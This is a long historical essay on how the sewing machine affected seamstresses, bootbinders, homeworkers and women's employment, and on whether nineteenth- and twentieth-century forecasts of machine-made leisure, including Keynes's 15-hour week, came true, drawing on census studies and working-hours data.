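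Later writers agree that the tailors feared for their living. They very likely did, but the defendants did not admit it. Each told the court he had gone to see the machine out of curiosity. The prosecutor replied with statistics to prove that machinery was good for industry.

In 1845, a reader of the *Journal de Villefranche* objected to the paper's praise for Thimonnier's improved sewing machine. ISMACS News' *Chimonnier, Inventor of the Sewing Machine* (2012) reprints parts of the exchange from a trade paper of 1881. The reader foresaw "the most fatal consequences" for women who sewed, and did not want the machine to spread unless seamstresses were first given another industry. Thimonnier answered that if the machine saved each person in France one franc a year on clothes and linen, the country would save 33 million francs, and every poor person would gain the product of a day's labour.

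This was the compensation theorists' case for cheaper goods. Thimonnier and his critic could both have been right, because a franc a year for everybody is a real gain but would not support a seamstress who had lost her work.

### Did anyone warn Walter Hunt?

The evidence for the best-known American warning is much weaker. According to Invention & Technology, word of Hunt's machine spread in the 1830s, and delegations from societies that helped needlewomen begged him to destroy it. Clergymen told him that it would drive thousands of women to prostitution or other crimes. Hunt sold his rights to a blacksmith, George Arrowsmith, who did not patent the machine because he did not want to be responsible for what it would do to needlewomen. In 1838 Hunt's daughter Caroline gave up a plan to make corsets with the machine. She later said that it would have been "injurious to the interests of hand-sewers".

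There is good evidence that Hunt's machine existed. In 1854 the US commissioner of patents accepted that Hunt had sewn cloth with it in 1834 or 1835. But the earliest printed mention of it that Cooper knew of is in an 1853 pamphlet from Singer's company. Howe was suing manufacturers at the time, and Singer's partner, Edward Clark, had promised Hunt $50,000 to help show that Howe was not the first inventor. Anyone hearing the case would want to know why Hunt had waited almost twenty years to apply for a patent, and concern for poor seamstresses was an answer that reflected well on him.

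Baron and Klepp note that the story surfaced only in the 1850s, and they think it was made up to explain the missing patent. They are probably right about the motive, since Hunt often neglected to patent things and gave up the safety pin to settle a $400 debt. A charitable visitor may have said something like this to him, because Carey and others had made needlewomen's poverty well known. But Invention & Technology cites no document from the 1830s for the visits, and Caroline Hunt's remark, made afterwards, supported the side that was paying her father. The story is better evidence of what Americans in the 1850s found believable than of what anyone predicted in 1834.

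### Rest for the housewife

Most of the hopeful forecasts were about a different woman, who sewed for her own family and could afford a machine. In 1855 *Godey's* called the sewing machine "The Queen of Inventions". Its editors described a friend from the Pennsylvania countryside who expected to do her year's sewing in a week and spend the time she saved on "mental culture", society and recreation. The article's title included the name of a manufacturer, Grover and Baker. In 1853 *Scientific American* had predicted, in a passage that Cooper quotes, that every private family with much sewing to do would soon own a machine.

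*The Sewing-Machine*, an article in the December 1857 issue of the American children's magazine *Robert Merry's Museum*, called the machine perhaps the most important labour-saving invention of the age. It predicted that the machine would do as much for health and morals as the steam engine or the telegraph. According to the article, one machine would do the work of ten people, so a mother could finish ten weeks' sewing in one, and daughters "wasting away in consumption" over the needle might recover. The article also praised the machine as an inexpensive servant that never asked for higher wages, although machines then cost around $100 or more and an average family's income was about $500 a year.

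The claim that a machine could sew ten times as fast as a woman was close to the manufacturer's own figure for a shirt. To do a year's sewing in a week, a machine would have to be more than fifty times as fast, and no machine came close to that speed in tests.

In January 1860 the *New York Times* called the sewing machine the best boon to woman in the nineteenth century. The 1860 article that Inverse reproduces reported that more than 3,000 machines were making shirts and collars in and around Troy, New York, and that the invention had created new branches of industry that paid very well. *Godey's* expected the machine to "banish ragged and unclad humanity". That forecast was about the price of clothes, and cheap clothes need not mean good wages for the people who sew them.

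Few of these writers asked how a seamstress would get a machine. Clark introduced an instalment plan at Singer, with $5 down and $3 to $5 a month. A New York shirtmaker on 50 cents a week, the average in 1853, earned less in a month than the smallest monthly payment.

The sewing machine also had doubters. Caroline Dall, who lectured in Boston on women's work, considered even the best machine of 1859 a poor substitute for the human hand, but that judgement was soon out of date. James Parton, an American writer whom Baron and Klepp quote, raised a better objection in 1867. He asked where one could find a woman whose sewing tired her less than before, because a woman who could make ten stitches in the time of one now put ten times as many into every garment. Every forecast of saved time assumed that families would want the same clothes as before, and Parton challenged that assumption.

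In 1869 Scientific American denied that the sewing machine saved the operator any labour, because she had to drive it with her legs for ten or twelve hours a day. It cited a Paris doctor, Guibout, who had found hollow cheeks, bent backs and stomach pains among machine operators in the city's hospitals. It warned that these effects would in time damage the human race. Guibout's patients were already in hospital, so his findings show little about operators in general. The magazine proposed using a small electric motor to drive the machine.

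### Marx's forecast

Karl Marx published the most detailed forecast in 1867, covering pay and the organisation of the trade as well as the number of jobs. In *Machinery and Modern Industry*, a chapter of *Capital*, he called the sewing machine "the decisively revolutionary machine" for dressmaking, tailoring, shoemaking, hat-making and many other sewing trades.

Marx expected the sewing machine's effects to vary among workers. The new machine hands were girls and young women, and their wages rose compared with those of people who sewed at home, many of whom were among the poorest of the poor. Better-paid craftsmen who competed with the machine earned less than before, and old women and very young children lost the lighter work. Marx also granted that the machine hands' hours, though long enough to harm them, were mostly shorter than under the old system.

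His gravest charge was that deaths from starvation in London had risen fearfully over ten years as machine sewing spread. His evidence was slight. A footnote lists six such deaths in one week of February 1864, with no comparable count from before the machines and no sign that the six people had sewn for a living. Hand sewers had been desperately poor for decades, so some may well have starved when pay rates fell, but the parallel rise does not show that machine sewing caused the deaths, since both could have risen as London grew.

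Marx's end-state forecast was that factories would absorb outwork. In the 1860s he saw a mixture of arrangements in England: some factories, some middlemen who crowded ten to fifty women around machines in garrets, and some families who worked at home with a machine of their own. The commonest was for an employer to keep many machines on his premises and send the goods out to homeworkers for the remaining stages. He thought these forms were temporary, for several reasons:

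- An employer could use the same machines for several trades, which made it worthwhile to bring those trades under one roof.
- Heavy investment in machines would flood the market with clothes and force homeworkers to sell up.
- Manufacturers with unsold machines would rent them out by the week, and the new competition would ruin people who had bought theirs.
- Steam would replace the operator's foot and finish off the small workshop.

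He added that the Factory Acts, which limited working hours and the employment of children, would speed the change because outwork depended on unlimited cheap labour.

It was a reasonable inference from cotton, where steam had favoured large mills. But a power loom ran largely by itself once set up, while a sewing machine always needed an operator, who could drive it well enough by foot. Marx had noted earlier in the chapter that makers built sewing machines to run on either human or mechanical power. Baron and Klepp found only five clothing firms with steam-driven machines in Philadelphia in 1870, all of them shirtmakers. As machines became cheaper, contractors sent much of the sewing back to homes and small workshops.

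## What the sewing machine did to sewing work, 1860–1914

Americans bought 45,000 sewing machines in 1865 and 570,000 in 1879. *Liberation Technology?* (2026), by the economists Ager and Coluccia, cites an estimate that more than half of American households owned one by then. Instalment payments and the quieter family model that Singer introduced in 1865 helped sales, and prices fell further in the late 1870s, when the leading makers stopped pooling their patents. *Scientific American* had forecast in 1853 that every family with much sewing to do would soon own a machine. This was roughly right for better-off families, but it took about 25 years. In 1875 a state survey of 216 skilled workers' families in Massachusetts found a machine in about 55 per cent of their homes, and poorer families surely had fewer.

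People who sewed for a living adopted the sewing machine faster. No dressmaking business in Boston used one in 1860, but 95 per cent did by 1870.

### How much more people had to buy

In the manufacturer's tests, a sewing machine cut the time needed to sew a gentleman's shirt to about one-eleventh. Shirt sewers as a group could therefore work as many hours as before only if people bought about eleven times as many shirts from them. The saving was smaller in a working factory, according to figures given around 1860 by Oliver Winchester, who made shirts in New Haven, Connecticut. Ager and Coluccia take his figures from Cooper's history. The last row of the table is calculated from the other rows.

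| | By hand | By machine |
|---|---|---|
| Shirts a week | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| Sewers | 2,000 | 400 |
| Weekly pay of each sewer | $3 | $4 |
| Weekly wage bill | $6,000 | $1,600 |
| Wages per shirt | 62.5 cents | 16.7 cents |

At $150 each, the machines paid for themselves in less than 14 weeks. Each operator earned a third more than a hand sewer, but the factory needed only a fifth as many people. Winchester would have had to sell five times as many shirts to employ all 2,000.

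The saving also depends on the $3 a week he allowed for hand sewers. New York's outworkers earned 5 cents a shirt in 1853, less than a third of the wages Winchester paid for a machine-sewn one, though they sewed simpler shirts.

Some of the extra demand came from population growth. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860 and 76 million in 1900, so a fivefold rise in output meant about twice as many garments per person, and an elevenfold rise nearly five times as many. Lower prices also raised sales, although a shirt's price fell by much less than its sewing time because buyers still had to pay for the cloth. Manufacturers also used the machine to sew boots, harness, gloves and book bindings.

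Demand also came from sewing that women had been doing at home without pay. When a family bought a shirt that the mother would once have made, the trade gained paid work even if nobody owned more shirts. People who feared for the seamstresses had overlooked this large amount of unpaid work. Nobody counted the hours Americans spent on paid and unpaid sewing, so it is unknown whether the total rose or fell.

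Thimonnier was right that machine sewing would make clothes cheaper. Winchester paid 46 cents less in wages per shirt, and he lowered the price. *Godey's* went too far in predicting an end to ragged clothing, because people could still be too poor to buy a cheap shirt.

### Jobs in Massachusetts

In 1865, a Massachusetts state count of 83,314 working women included 4,381 seamstresses, 3,855 tailoresses, 3,487 dressmakers and 2,388 milliners, who made hats. Ager and Coluccia use the federal census to follow the industries that adopted the sewing machine, mainly factory clothing, footwear and leather goods.

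| Workers in Massachusetts | 1860 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Women in industries that adopted the machine | 3,079 | 20,599 |
| Men in those industries | 35,404 | 48,774 |
| Women in all other work | 73,489 | 310,867 |

Women's share of the workers in these industries rose from 8 to 30 per cent. But these industries accounted for only about 7 per cent of the increase in the number of working women, so the sewing machine cannot have been the main reason that more women in Massachusetts worked for pay. The figures also overstate the growth in sewing jobs, because they leave out most dressmakers, milliners and seamstresses, who are in a separate census category, and because census-takers often missed women who sewed at home. A woman who gave up outwork for a factory job could therefore appear as a new worker.

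To separate the machine's effect from everything else that was changing, Ager and Coluccia compared 302 towns between 1850 and 1900. They measured two kinds of exposure:

- **Factory machines.** They took the share of a town's workers who were already in the relevant industries in 1860, before most factories had machines. It ranged from zero to over half.
- **Household machines.** They searched business directories for the year in which a sewing-machine shop first opened in the town. About a third of the towns ever had one.

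They then asked whether women's work and families changed more in towns with greater exposure. This comparison assumes that the towns would otherwise have followed similar paths. They had done so beforehand for most outcomes, and also for women's total employment before a shop opened. For factory exposure, nobody can check the earlier path of women's total employment, because the effects are measured from 1860 and the census did not record women's occupations before then.

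Women's employment in the industries that used the machine rose with factory exposure and with the opening of a shop. Ager and Coluccia measure these effects in standard deviations, which show how widely the towns differ from their average. In a town with one standard deviation more factory exposure, the share of women working in these industries rose by 0.27 standard deviations. The opening of a shop raised it by 0.54 standard deviations. Men's employment showed no comparable change.

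Factory exposure had a much weaker effect on women's paid work overall, about 0.05 of a standard deviation, and the effect had faded by 1900. In these towns, women's employment fell in dressmaking shops and rose in shoe factories and general stores. Ager and Coluccia conclude that the new jobs outweighed the displacement. That is convincing for the industries that used the machines, but the factories may have moved women from one kind of sewing to another more than they brought women into paid work.

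In towns where a shop opened, women's total employment rose by 0.26 of a standard deviation. This looks large for a household appliance, and one reason may be that dealers chose towns with growing populations. Ager and Coluccia account for general local growth by comparing industries within the same town, but this would not rule out a local boom in shoes or clothing that attracted both dealers and women workers.

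The sewing trade as a whole still had work for women after the machine arrived, despite fears that it would not. Those fears were closer to the truth for independent dressmakers and seamstresses in factory towns. Factories also mostly hired young, unmarried women, so a widow with small children who had lived by outwork was less likely to get one of the new jobs.

### Poorer and wealthier women

Changes among rich and poor went in opposite directions, so they don't show up in town averages. To find them, Ager and Coluccia followed about 100,000 women from one census to the next. Women are hard to trace in old records because most changed their surname at marriage, so the researchers relied on links that genealogists had made between family records. They grouped the women by their household's wealth in 1860 and compared those who were still girls when the machines arrived with slightly older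 women from the same towns.

| | Where factories used the machine | Where a shop sold it |
|---|---|---|
| Women from the poorest quarter of households | More paid work, in better-paid occupations; fewer children; less likely to be married | More paid work; no clear change in number of children |
| Women from the wealthiest quarter | No clear change | Less paid work; more children; more likely to be married |

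Most women left paid work when they married, so a young woman who could earn a factory wage had more to lose by marrying early. Wealthier women had no such reason to wait, because their class looked down on paid work outside the home and they had few respectable jobs open to them besides teaching. By 1900 the differences in marriage and family size had narrowed but not disappeared, which suggests that some women had put off marriage and children rather than given them up.

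The results for factories are easier to trust than those for household machines. Nobody recorded which women in the sample owned a machine, so the second column of the table shows only what happened in towns where they could buy one. Ager and Coluccia also had to infer which occupations were better paid from a score for each occupation's usual pay, because the census did not ask about wages.

Nobody kept records of how wealthier women spent their days, so it is hard to tell whether they got the rest that *Godey's* and others had promised them. A woman who used the time she saved on sewing to bring up another child gained little leisure. Parton's objection that women would put more stitches into every garment is equally hard to test.

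The evidence is slightly better for the "mental culture" that the magazine's friend from Pennsylvania looked forward to. American women founded many clubs for reading, charity and civic reform in the late nineteenth century. Using a history published in 1898, Ager and Coluccia found more Massachusetts clubs in towns with a sewing-machine shop, but only where a larger share of the women came from wealthier households. Factory exposure made no difference. They do not claim that the machine caused the clubs, and a town with many prosperous women would have been a good place to open either a club or a shop.

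### Singer's agents and dressmaking at home

Wealthier women might use a sewing machine at home to save time, but poorer women could use one to earn money. In *‘The Queen of Inventions’*, Arenas-Arroyo (2025) studied this paid use across the United States. Singer at first sold its machines through independent agents on commission, and local newspapers carried notices when an agent arrived. Arenas-Arroyo searched a newspaper archive for the first such notice in each place, then compared the dates with the occupations of women aged 18 to 60 in the 1860, 1870 and 1880 censuses.

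Ten years after an agent arrived in a county, the share of women working as dressmakers or seamstresses was 0.3 percentage points higher. That is three women in a thousand, but a 27 per cent rise, because just 1.1 per cent of women did this work on average. Among married women the rise was 36 per cent, from a base of 0.8 per cent. Single women who headed a household had the largest increase in percentage points, at 0.6. Black women saw no clear gain.

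The share of newspaper advertisements that were for dressmakers also grew after an agent came, so demand for sewing seems to have risen along with the number of women offering it. This fits the Massachusetts results, in which factory machines reduced work in dressmaking shops but the opening of a retailer did not. A dressmaker could use a machine on the long seams of a gown and still do the cutting and fitting that customers paid her for.

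The evidence from the largest cities conflicts. City directories for Boston and New York imply that the share of women working as dressmakers rose by about 20 per cent over ten years of Singer's presence, while the census implies a fall of 19 per cent. Arenas-Arroyo attributes the gap to census-takers' habit of recording married women who sewed for money as "keeping house", and treats the census results as a lower limit. Census-takers certainly did undercount these women, but this would produce a fall only if the undercounting grew worse as the machines spread. Competition from clothing factories could also explain a fall, and two cities are too few to settle the matter.

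Arenas-Arroyo found that children gained too. Ten years after an agent's arrival, the share of children aged 4 to 14 who worked had fallen by nearly one percentage point, from an average of 4 per cent, and school attendance had risen by 1.7 points from 54 per cent. Child labour fell most among boys, children over ten and the children of single mothers, as one would expect if a mother's earnings replaced a son's. It hardly changed among girls, and Black children saw no clear benefit. By 1900, those who had grown up with an agent in the county were slightly more likely on average to be literate and employed.

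Agents may have gone first to counties that were already prospering. Arenas-Arroyo found no sign that county trends differed before the agents arrived, but three censuses provide little earlier history to compare. The study accounted for new school attendance laws, an obvious alternative explanation for the results on children.

In the 1850s, writers in *The Lily*, the first feminist periodical in the United States, expected the sewing machine to ease the seamstress's burden, as Kramarae recounts. It probably did for some women who could buy one and find their own customers. Singer's advertising claimed that any good operator could earn $1,000 a year. In 1880, seamstresses in Massachusetts outside Boston averaged $5.50 a week, or $286 for a full year's work.

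### The women who bound boots

British bootmaking provides better evidence of what happened to the women who already did the work when the machine came, which American averages do not show. Before the machine, a bootmaker cut the leather, and a binder, usually a woman, sewed the pieces of the upper together by hand. Organised workers kept Singer's machine for this task out of England in 1855, but manufacturers were using it by 1858. The other steps then held up production, so manufacturers began to mechanise those too.

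Employment in English bootmaking barely changed, from about 220,000 workers in 1851 to 213,000 in 1911, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics, even though a worker using the new methods could produce more than four times as much. Cheaper boots raised sales, and England's population doubled. If the whole trade had become four times as productive, each person would have had to buy about twice as many boots to keep employment steady, leaving exports aside.

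The economic historian Hillary Vipond used individual census records to see who held these jobs. The summary of her recent paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), confirms that new jobs nearly made up for the craft jobs lost and adds that incumbent bootmakers "were rarely displaced". Most kept their old work, and the craft shrank because young men stopped entering it. Vipond told Platypus Economics that the slow pace of the change was a large part of the reason.

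Binders fared much worse. In preliminary results from *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2020), Vipond estimated that the machines put about 30,000 women bootmakers out of work. Nearly every county lost 90 per cent of its binders. Women took most of the new jobs as sewing machinists, but those jobs were concentrated in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire. Binders had lived all over England, so one in Devon, for example, would have had to move across the country to keep stitching boots.

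Later versions of the study may have revised the figure of 30,000, but Ager and Coluccia also cite Vipond's 2025 paper for job losses among women already in the trade. The finding that incumbents were rarely displaced therefore probably describes the men, who made up most of the trade. The machine took over nearly all of a binder's work at once, whereas a craftsman who made whole boots could carry on with his other tasks. In 1845 a French newspaper reader wanted seamstresses to have another industry to work in before the sewing machine spread, which would also have helped England's binders.

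### Pay and the sweated trades

The 1860 newspaper article's forecast of well-paid new branches of industry was too hopeful for most sewing workers. Winchester's machine operators did earn more than hand sewers, and scattered evidence indicates that many other operators did too. This supports Marx's observation that machine operators were better paid than the poorest homeworkers. But pay within the sewing trades still depended heavily on skill. In Massachusetts outside Boston in 1880, milliners averaged $12.50 a week, dressmakers $10.22, tailoresses $6.50 and seamstresses $5.50. Tailoresses had once ranked between dressmakers and seamstresses, but many now became machine operators in factories or contractors' workshops.

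The machine also gave homeworkers a new expense. Few tailoresses could afford to buy a machine, so many rented one from a contractor or a shop. A woman with a rented machine could sew more pieces in an hour, but she kept the gain only if the pay per piece did not fall. Suppose she sewed five times as many shirts and the contractor cut the pay per shirt to a fifth. She would earn the same as before but also have to pay rent on the machine.

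Contractors could cut pay rates because so many women needed work they could do at home, as they had before the machine. History Today's *Sewing Machines* describes the same pressure on rates in British "slop work", the sewing of cheap goods at home, where women also lost pay for small errors and had little work in the slack season.

Critics called such work a sweated trade, meaning one with very low pay, very long hours and unhealthy workrooms. A House of Lords committee investigated sweating in tailoring, shirtmaking, bootmaking and other trades between 1888 and 1890. Some people blamed machinery for dividing the work into steps simple enough for unskilled workers. The committee answered that some large factories with good conditions also used machinery and divided labour as far as they could. This is a good reason to doubt that the machine itself caused sweating. Carey had described much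 the same poverty among Philadelphia's hand sewers in the 1830s, and the machine had not ended it.

Parliament did not legislate for minimum pay until 1909, when the Trade Boards Act created boards of employers, workers and independent members to set the lowest legal rates in four trades. The largest was ready-made and wholesale tailoring. The first minimum for women in tailoring was 3¼ pence an hour and took effect in 1913. Parliament extended the system to shirtmaking the same year.

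Factory work brought dangers of its own. On 25 March 1911 a fire at the Triangle company, which made women's blouses on the upper floors of a New York building, killed 146 people, most of them young immigrant women, some of whom had found an exit door locked. Triangle's machines ran on electric power, much as *Scientific American* had proposed in 1869 to spare operators' legs. The magazine's warning that treadle machines would damage the human race proved wrong, but its concern for operators' safety as well as their output was justified.

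### Why outwork survived

Marx predicted in 1867 that factories would absorb the work that employers sent out to homes, and that women would work the new machines. He was right about the women, and largely right about factories in footwear. Massachusetts shoe manufacturers brought the stitching of uppers into factories, and the English trade became concentrated in two counties. Part of the clothing trade also moved into factories. Hannam's *The Employment of Working-Class Women in Leeds, 1880-1914* (1984) describes how the factory system transformed women's industrial work in the city and how women came to predominate in its ready-made tailoring.

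Marx was wrong about much of the rest of the clothing trade. Contractors in London and New York were still sending garments to homes and small workshops on the eve of the First World War, and the British trade boards had to set piece rates for homeworkers more than forty years after he called their kind of work temporary. He had also expected competition to ruin people who bought their own machines, but in the United States, at least, home dressmaking grew where Singer's agents sold sewing machines.

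Bootmaking probably moved into factories while much clothes-making stayed in homes because boots required more kinds of machines. By the end of the century a boot factory used a series of them, for soles and heels as well as uppers, and few would fit in a kitchen. Most garments needed only a sewing machine, an iron and a lot of handwork. The Factory Acts may also have helped outwork survive, because inspectors watched factories much more closely than homes. Demand for clothes was seasonal too, and a contractor who sent his sewing out paid no wages in the slack months and no rent on an idle workroom.

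## Forecasts of a life of leisure, 1833–1930, and the hours people work now

*Godey's* promised its readers rest from one chore, but other nineteenth-century writers forecast that machines would end all toil for everyone. Most of them thought this depended on who owned the machines.

### Paradise in ten years

In *The paradise within the reach of all men, without labour*, the German-born engineer J. A. Etzler (1833) promised Americans that within ten years they would have a world of palaces and gardens, where everyone would have whatever they wanted without work or payment.

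Etzler based his plan on power from wind, tides and the sun's heat, which use up no fuel, and he set out to show how much each could supply. A sailing ship that kept pace with a 50-horsepower steamboat exposed about 5,000 square feet of sail and hull to the wind, so he estimated that wind supplied one horsepower for every 100 square feet.

Etzler supposed that one man with the first set of machinery could do the work of 1,000 men, worth $200,000 a year at $200 a man. He also supposed that each set could make nine more like it every year, so one set in the second year would become 1,000 in the fifth, and five years later the machines could cover the world. In a community of 3,000 to 4,000 people, one to three at a time would tend the kitchen and the machines, so each adult's turn would come less than once a year.

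No machine of the 1830s could copy itself, and Etzler's financial projections were also inconsistent. He valued the fifth year's output at $200 million, the wages of the million labourers it would replace. But he also expected goods to become "as cheap as water", in which case nobody would pay those prices.

He wrote that if individuals owned such machines, the price of labour would sink almost to nothing and violence would follow. He therefore wanted an association to own them, with shares starting at $20 that buyers could pay for partly in work. He compared the price of a share to that of a lottery ticket, but by his own figure for wages, $20 was about five weeks' pay.

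No paradise had appeared by the end of the ten years. In 1848 the economist John Stuart Mill, in his *Principles of Political Economy*, thought it questionable whether all the inventions so far had "lightened the day's toil of any human being". He wrote that they had let more people live the same life of drudgery and more manufacturers make fortunes. Mill gave no figures, but only a year earlier Parliament had voted to limit women and young people in textile mills to ten hours of work a day. He thought machines could still shorten work if countries had fairer institutions and slower population growth.

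### Machines in common ownership

Marx began the machinery chapter of *Capital* with Mill's remark and replied that lightening toil had never been capitalists' purpose in using machines. In notebooks of 1857–58, first published in 1939, he had described where he thought mechanisation could lead, without setting a date. Workers would supervise production rather than carry it out. Wealth would depend more on science and machinery than on hours of labour, and people could measure it by their free time. Capitalists would bring this about by cutting the labour each product needed, but they would turn the hours saved into more output and profit. Workers would have the free time only once they controlled the surplus.

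His son-in-law Paul Lafargue wanted the free time at once. In *The Right to Be Lazy* (1883), he called for a law against working more than three hours a day. He pointed out that a good hand knitter made five stitches a minute and a circular knitting machine made 30,000, so the machine did as much in one minute as she did in 100 hours. The arithmetic is correct but, as with the sewing machine, forming stitches is only part of making a garment. Lafargue also argued that higher wages and shorter hours would push employers to improve their machines, much as weavers' high pay had encouraged the power loom. He wrote little about ownership in the pamphlet, though his party wanted industry to be owned in common.

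In *Looking Backward* (1888), a novel by the American journalist Edward Bellamy, the hero falls asleep in Boston in 1887 and wakes in 2000 to find that the nation owns all industry and pays everyone the same. People work from 21 to 45, with shorter hours in the most unpleasant trades, and then retire. Bellamy expected this leisure to come more from organisation than from machines. A single national employer would end the waste of competition, and public kitchens and laundries would take over most housework.

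In *The Soul of Man under Socialism* (1891), Oscar Wilde argued that machines should do nearly all dull work, including mining coal, stoking steamers, cleaning streets and running messages on wet days. He wrote that if one man owned a machine that did the work of 500, he would keep the proceeds and 500 men would go hungry, but if everyone owned it, everyone would gain. Wilde gave no date and left scientists to work out how to build such machines.

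These forecasts are hard to judge because most of them depended on a change of ownership that never happened in the countries with the best machines. But Bellamy set his forecast in 2000 and had people retiring at 45. The average American worker worked 1,878 hours that year, according to *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds* (Huberman and Minns, 2005), and few people retired at 45.

### Keynes's two forecasts

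In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes expected invention and compound interest to bring leisure without any change of ownership. He first gave the essay as a talk in 1928, before the slump, and published it in October 1930, when the slump was well under way.

Keynes argued that living standards had barely changed for thousands of years before 1700 and had since risen about fourfold in Europe and the United States. If capital kept growing by 2 per cent a year, the world would have about seven and a half times as much in a century. Technical efficiency was growing too, by more than 1 per cent a year even in Europe. He therefore predicted that people in "progressive countries" would live four to eight times as well in a hundred years, provided there were no important wars and no important rise in population.

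At that point, he thought, people would have all they needed for its own sake and would turn to other things. They would still want some work to feel content, so they should share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week. He called the unemployment that machines were causing in the meantime "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". But he dreaded the leisure, which he feared would bring a general "nervous breakdown" of the kind he saw among well-to-do wives whose wealth had taken away their traditional tasks.

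Keynes was right about growth. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, puts British output per person in 2011 at 5.15 times its 1931 level, already inside the range Keynes forecast, with almost twenty years to go. To leave that range by 2030, output per person would have to fall by more than a fifth from its 2011 level or rise by more than half, and Britain's slow growth since then has not brought it close to either. Most other advanced economies have grown faster than Britain since 1931. This growth came despite a world war, which Keynes had assumed would not happen.

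He has also been right so far that mass unemployment would pass. The OECD (2026) put the unemployment rate across its member countries, most of them rich, at 4.9 per cent in May 2026. The rate was rising, but employment rates were still at historic highs.

The forecast of a 15-hour week, or 780 hours a year, has failed. British men averaged 2,500 hours in 1931 and still worked 1,840 in 2011. *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JILPT, collects OECD figures for 17 countries, covering both sexes and including part-timers. Germany had the lowest figure in 2024, at 1,331 hours, compared with 1,512 in Britain, 1,617 in Japan, 1,796 in the United States and 2,193 in Mexico. JILPT warns against ranking countries by these figures because national methods differ, but no difference in method would bring even Germany's figure close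 to 780.

Annual working hours in the United States fell by 86 between 1985 and 2024, and at that pace they would reach 780 in about 460 years. In Britain, they were slightly higher in 2024 than in 2010.

Shorter hours reduce output, so each of the two forecasts made the other harder to meet. If the same share of people worked, living four times as well on 15 hours a week as people did on 48 would require nearly 13 times as much output per hour, and living eight times as well would require nearly 26 times as much. Output per hour would have to grow by 2.6 to 3.3 per cent a year for a century. Keynes expected faster progress ahead, but the rate he felt safe in giving for Europe was "more than 1 per cent".

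### Working hours since 1870

Huberman and Minns collected figures for 14 countries from 1870 to 2000. Four of them show the general course.

| Annual hours per worker | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 1973 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 2,112 | 1,919 | 1,653 |
| France | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,198 | 2,045 | 1,849 | 1,443 |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 2,372 | 1,808 | 1,463 |
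| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 2,008 | 1,942 | 1,878 |

The figures up to 1929 are for full-time production workers, while those from 1950 cover everyone with a job. Some of the later fall therefore comes from the spread of part-time work.

By 1929 Mill's doubt was out of date, since the British working year had shortened by about 500 hours since 1870, mostly after 1913. If the 1913–1929 trend had continued, British hours would have reached 780 a year in the late 1980s, so in 1930 a date of 2030 could look cautious. But Huberman and Minns link much of the change around the First World War to politics: more men had the vote, unions were stronger, and the new International Labour Organization was promoting an eight-hour day. A country can adopt the eight-hour day only once, so that part of the fall could not be repeated.

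Higher pay had a much weaker effect on hours. Between 1870 and 1900, men's working week shortened by about 1 per cent for every 10 per cent rise in wages. If that relationship had held after 1930, an eightfold rise in wages would have cut a 48-hour week to about 39 hours. Hours would have had to respond more than five times as strongly for the week to fall to 15. In 2000, British men with full-time jobs worked 42 hours a week, only five fewer than full-time workers in 1929.

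People increasingly took their extra free time as whole days off. Holidays and paid leave in Britain rose from 14 days a year in 1870 to 32.5 in 2000, and in the United States from 4 to 20. Our World in Data describes the same shift in the United States after 1940, towards holidays, sick leave and earlier retirement.

### Longer lives and longer retirements

Crafts argues that Keynes comes out much better over a whole lifetime. In 1931 a 20-year-old British man could expect 4.7 years of retirement, on the death rates and working habits of the time. By 2011 he could expect 16.4. Crafts adds up the waking hours such a man could expect to have outside paid work:

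| | Paid work | Housework and leisure |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 20 in 1931 | 106,100 hours | 169,152 hours |
| Man aged 20 in 2011 | 79,175 hours | 267,959 hours |
| What Keynes might have predicted | 35,233 hours | 258,720 hours |

Keynes made no forecast about lifetimes, so the last row is Crafts's reconstruction. It assumes a 15-hour week, retirement at 65 and the life expectancy of 1961, which was roughly the best that experts of the 1930s thought possible. By this measure, men gained slightly more free time than Keynes would have predicted, 58 per cent compared with 53.

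This is true, but it gives little support to the forecast that machines would shorten work. The man of 2011 has about 98,800 more hours outside paid work than the man of 1931. About 71,900 of them come from living longer, which wealth and technology helped make possible, and only 26,900 from working less. Keynes was writing about the working week, though, and the man of 2011 still spends more than twice as long in paid work as his forecast implies.

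Housework also takes up some of the gain. Crafts estimates that leisure alone rose by 42 per cent, compared with the 56.5 per cent that Keynes might have expected. The gap is uncertain because nobody recorded how much housework British men did in 1931, and Crafts guessed that it was half the level of the early 1970s.

Longer lives may have helped to keep the working week long. A British man of 65 could expect to live another 11.4 years in 1931 and another 18.3 in 2011, so by 2011 he needed about 1.6 times the savings to support the same yearly spending. Someone who cuts his hours at 40 can save less for his old age. This probably explains part of why people got less leisure than forecast, though not why hours stayed long among people who saved little.

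### More work for mother

Neither Keynes nor the official figures on hours included housework, which was most of the work women did. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan asked why a century of household machines had left American housewives so busy. Part of her answer is that the machines often replaced somebody else's labour. The iron stove saved men from cutting so much firewood, but the woman who used it could cook several dishes at once, and her family came to expect them. With washing machines, housewives did laundry that many families had sent out or paid a laundress to do, and people began to change their clothes more often. Cars ended many home deliveries, so housewives did the driving. James Parton had noticed a similar rise in standards with the sewing machine.

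The economist Valerie Ramey measured changes in hours of housework in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009). No single survey covers the whole century, so she linked early time diaries, most of which covered particular groups such as farm wives, to modern national surveys. She found that women of prime working age did about six hours less housework a week in 1965 than in 1900, and a further 12 hours less by 2005. Men's housework rose by 13 hours a week over the century. Averaged over the whole population, housework per person rose slightly. American output per hour rose eightfold over the century, according to NBER's *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America*.

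Ramey's figures show that women eventually did much less housework, contrary to what Cowan's title suggests. Much of that fall came as women took paid jobs and men did more at home. In estimates by Ramey and Neville Francis, which Crafts cites for Americans aged 25 to 54, the two changes closely offset each other.

| Hours a week | Men, 1930 | Women, 1930 | Men, 1970 | Women, 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
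| Paid work | 44.7 | 10.1 | 40.1 | 15.7 |
| Housework | 5.8 | 45.9 | 12.0 | 39.1 |

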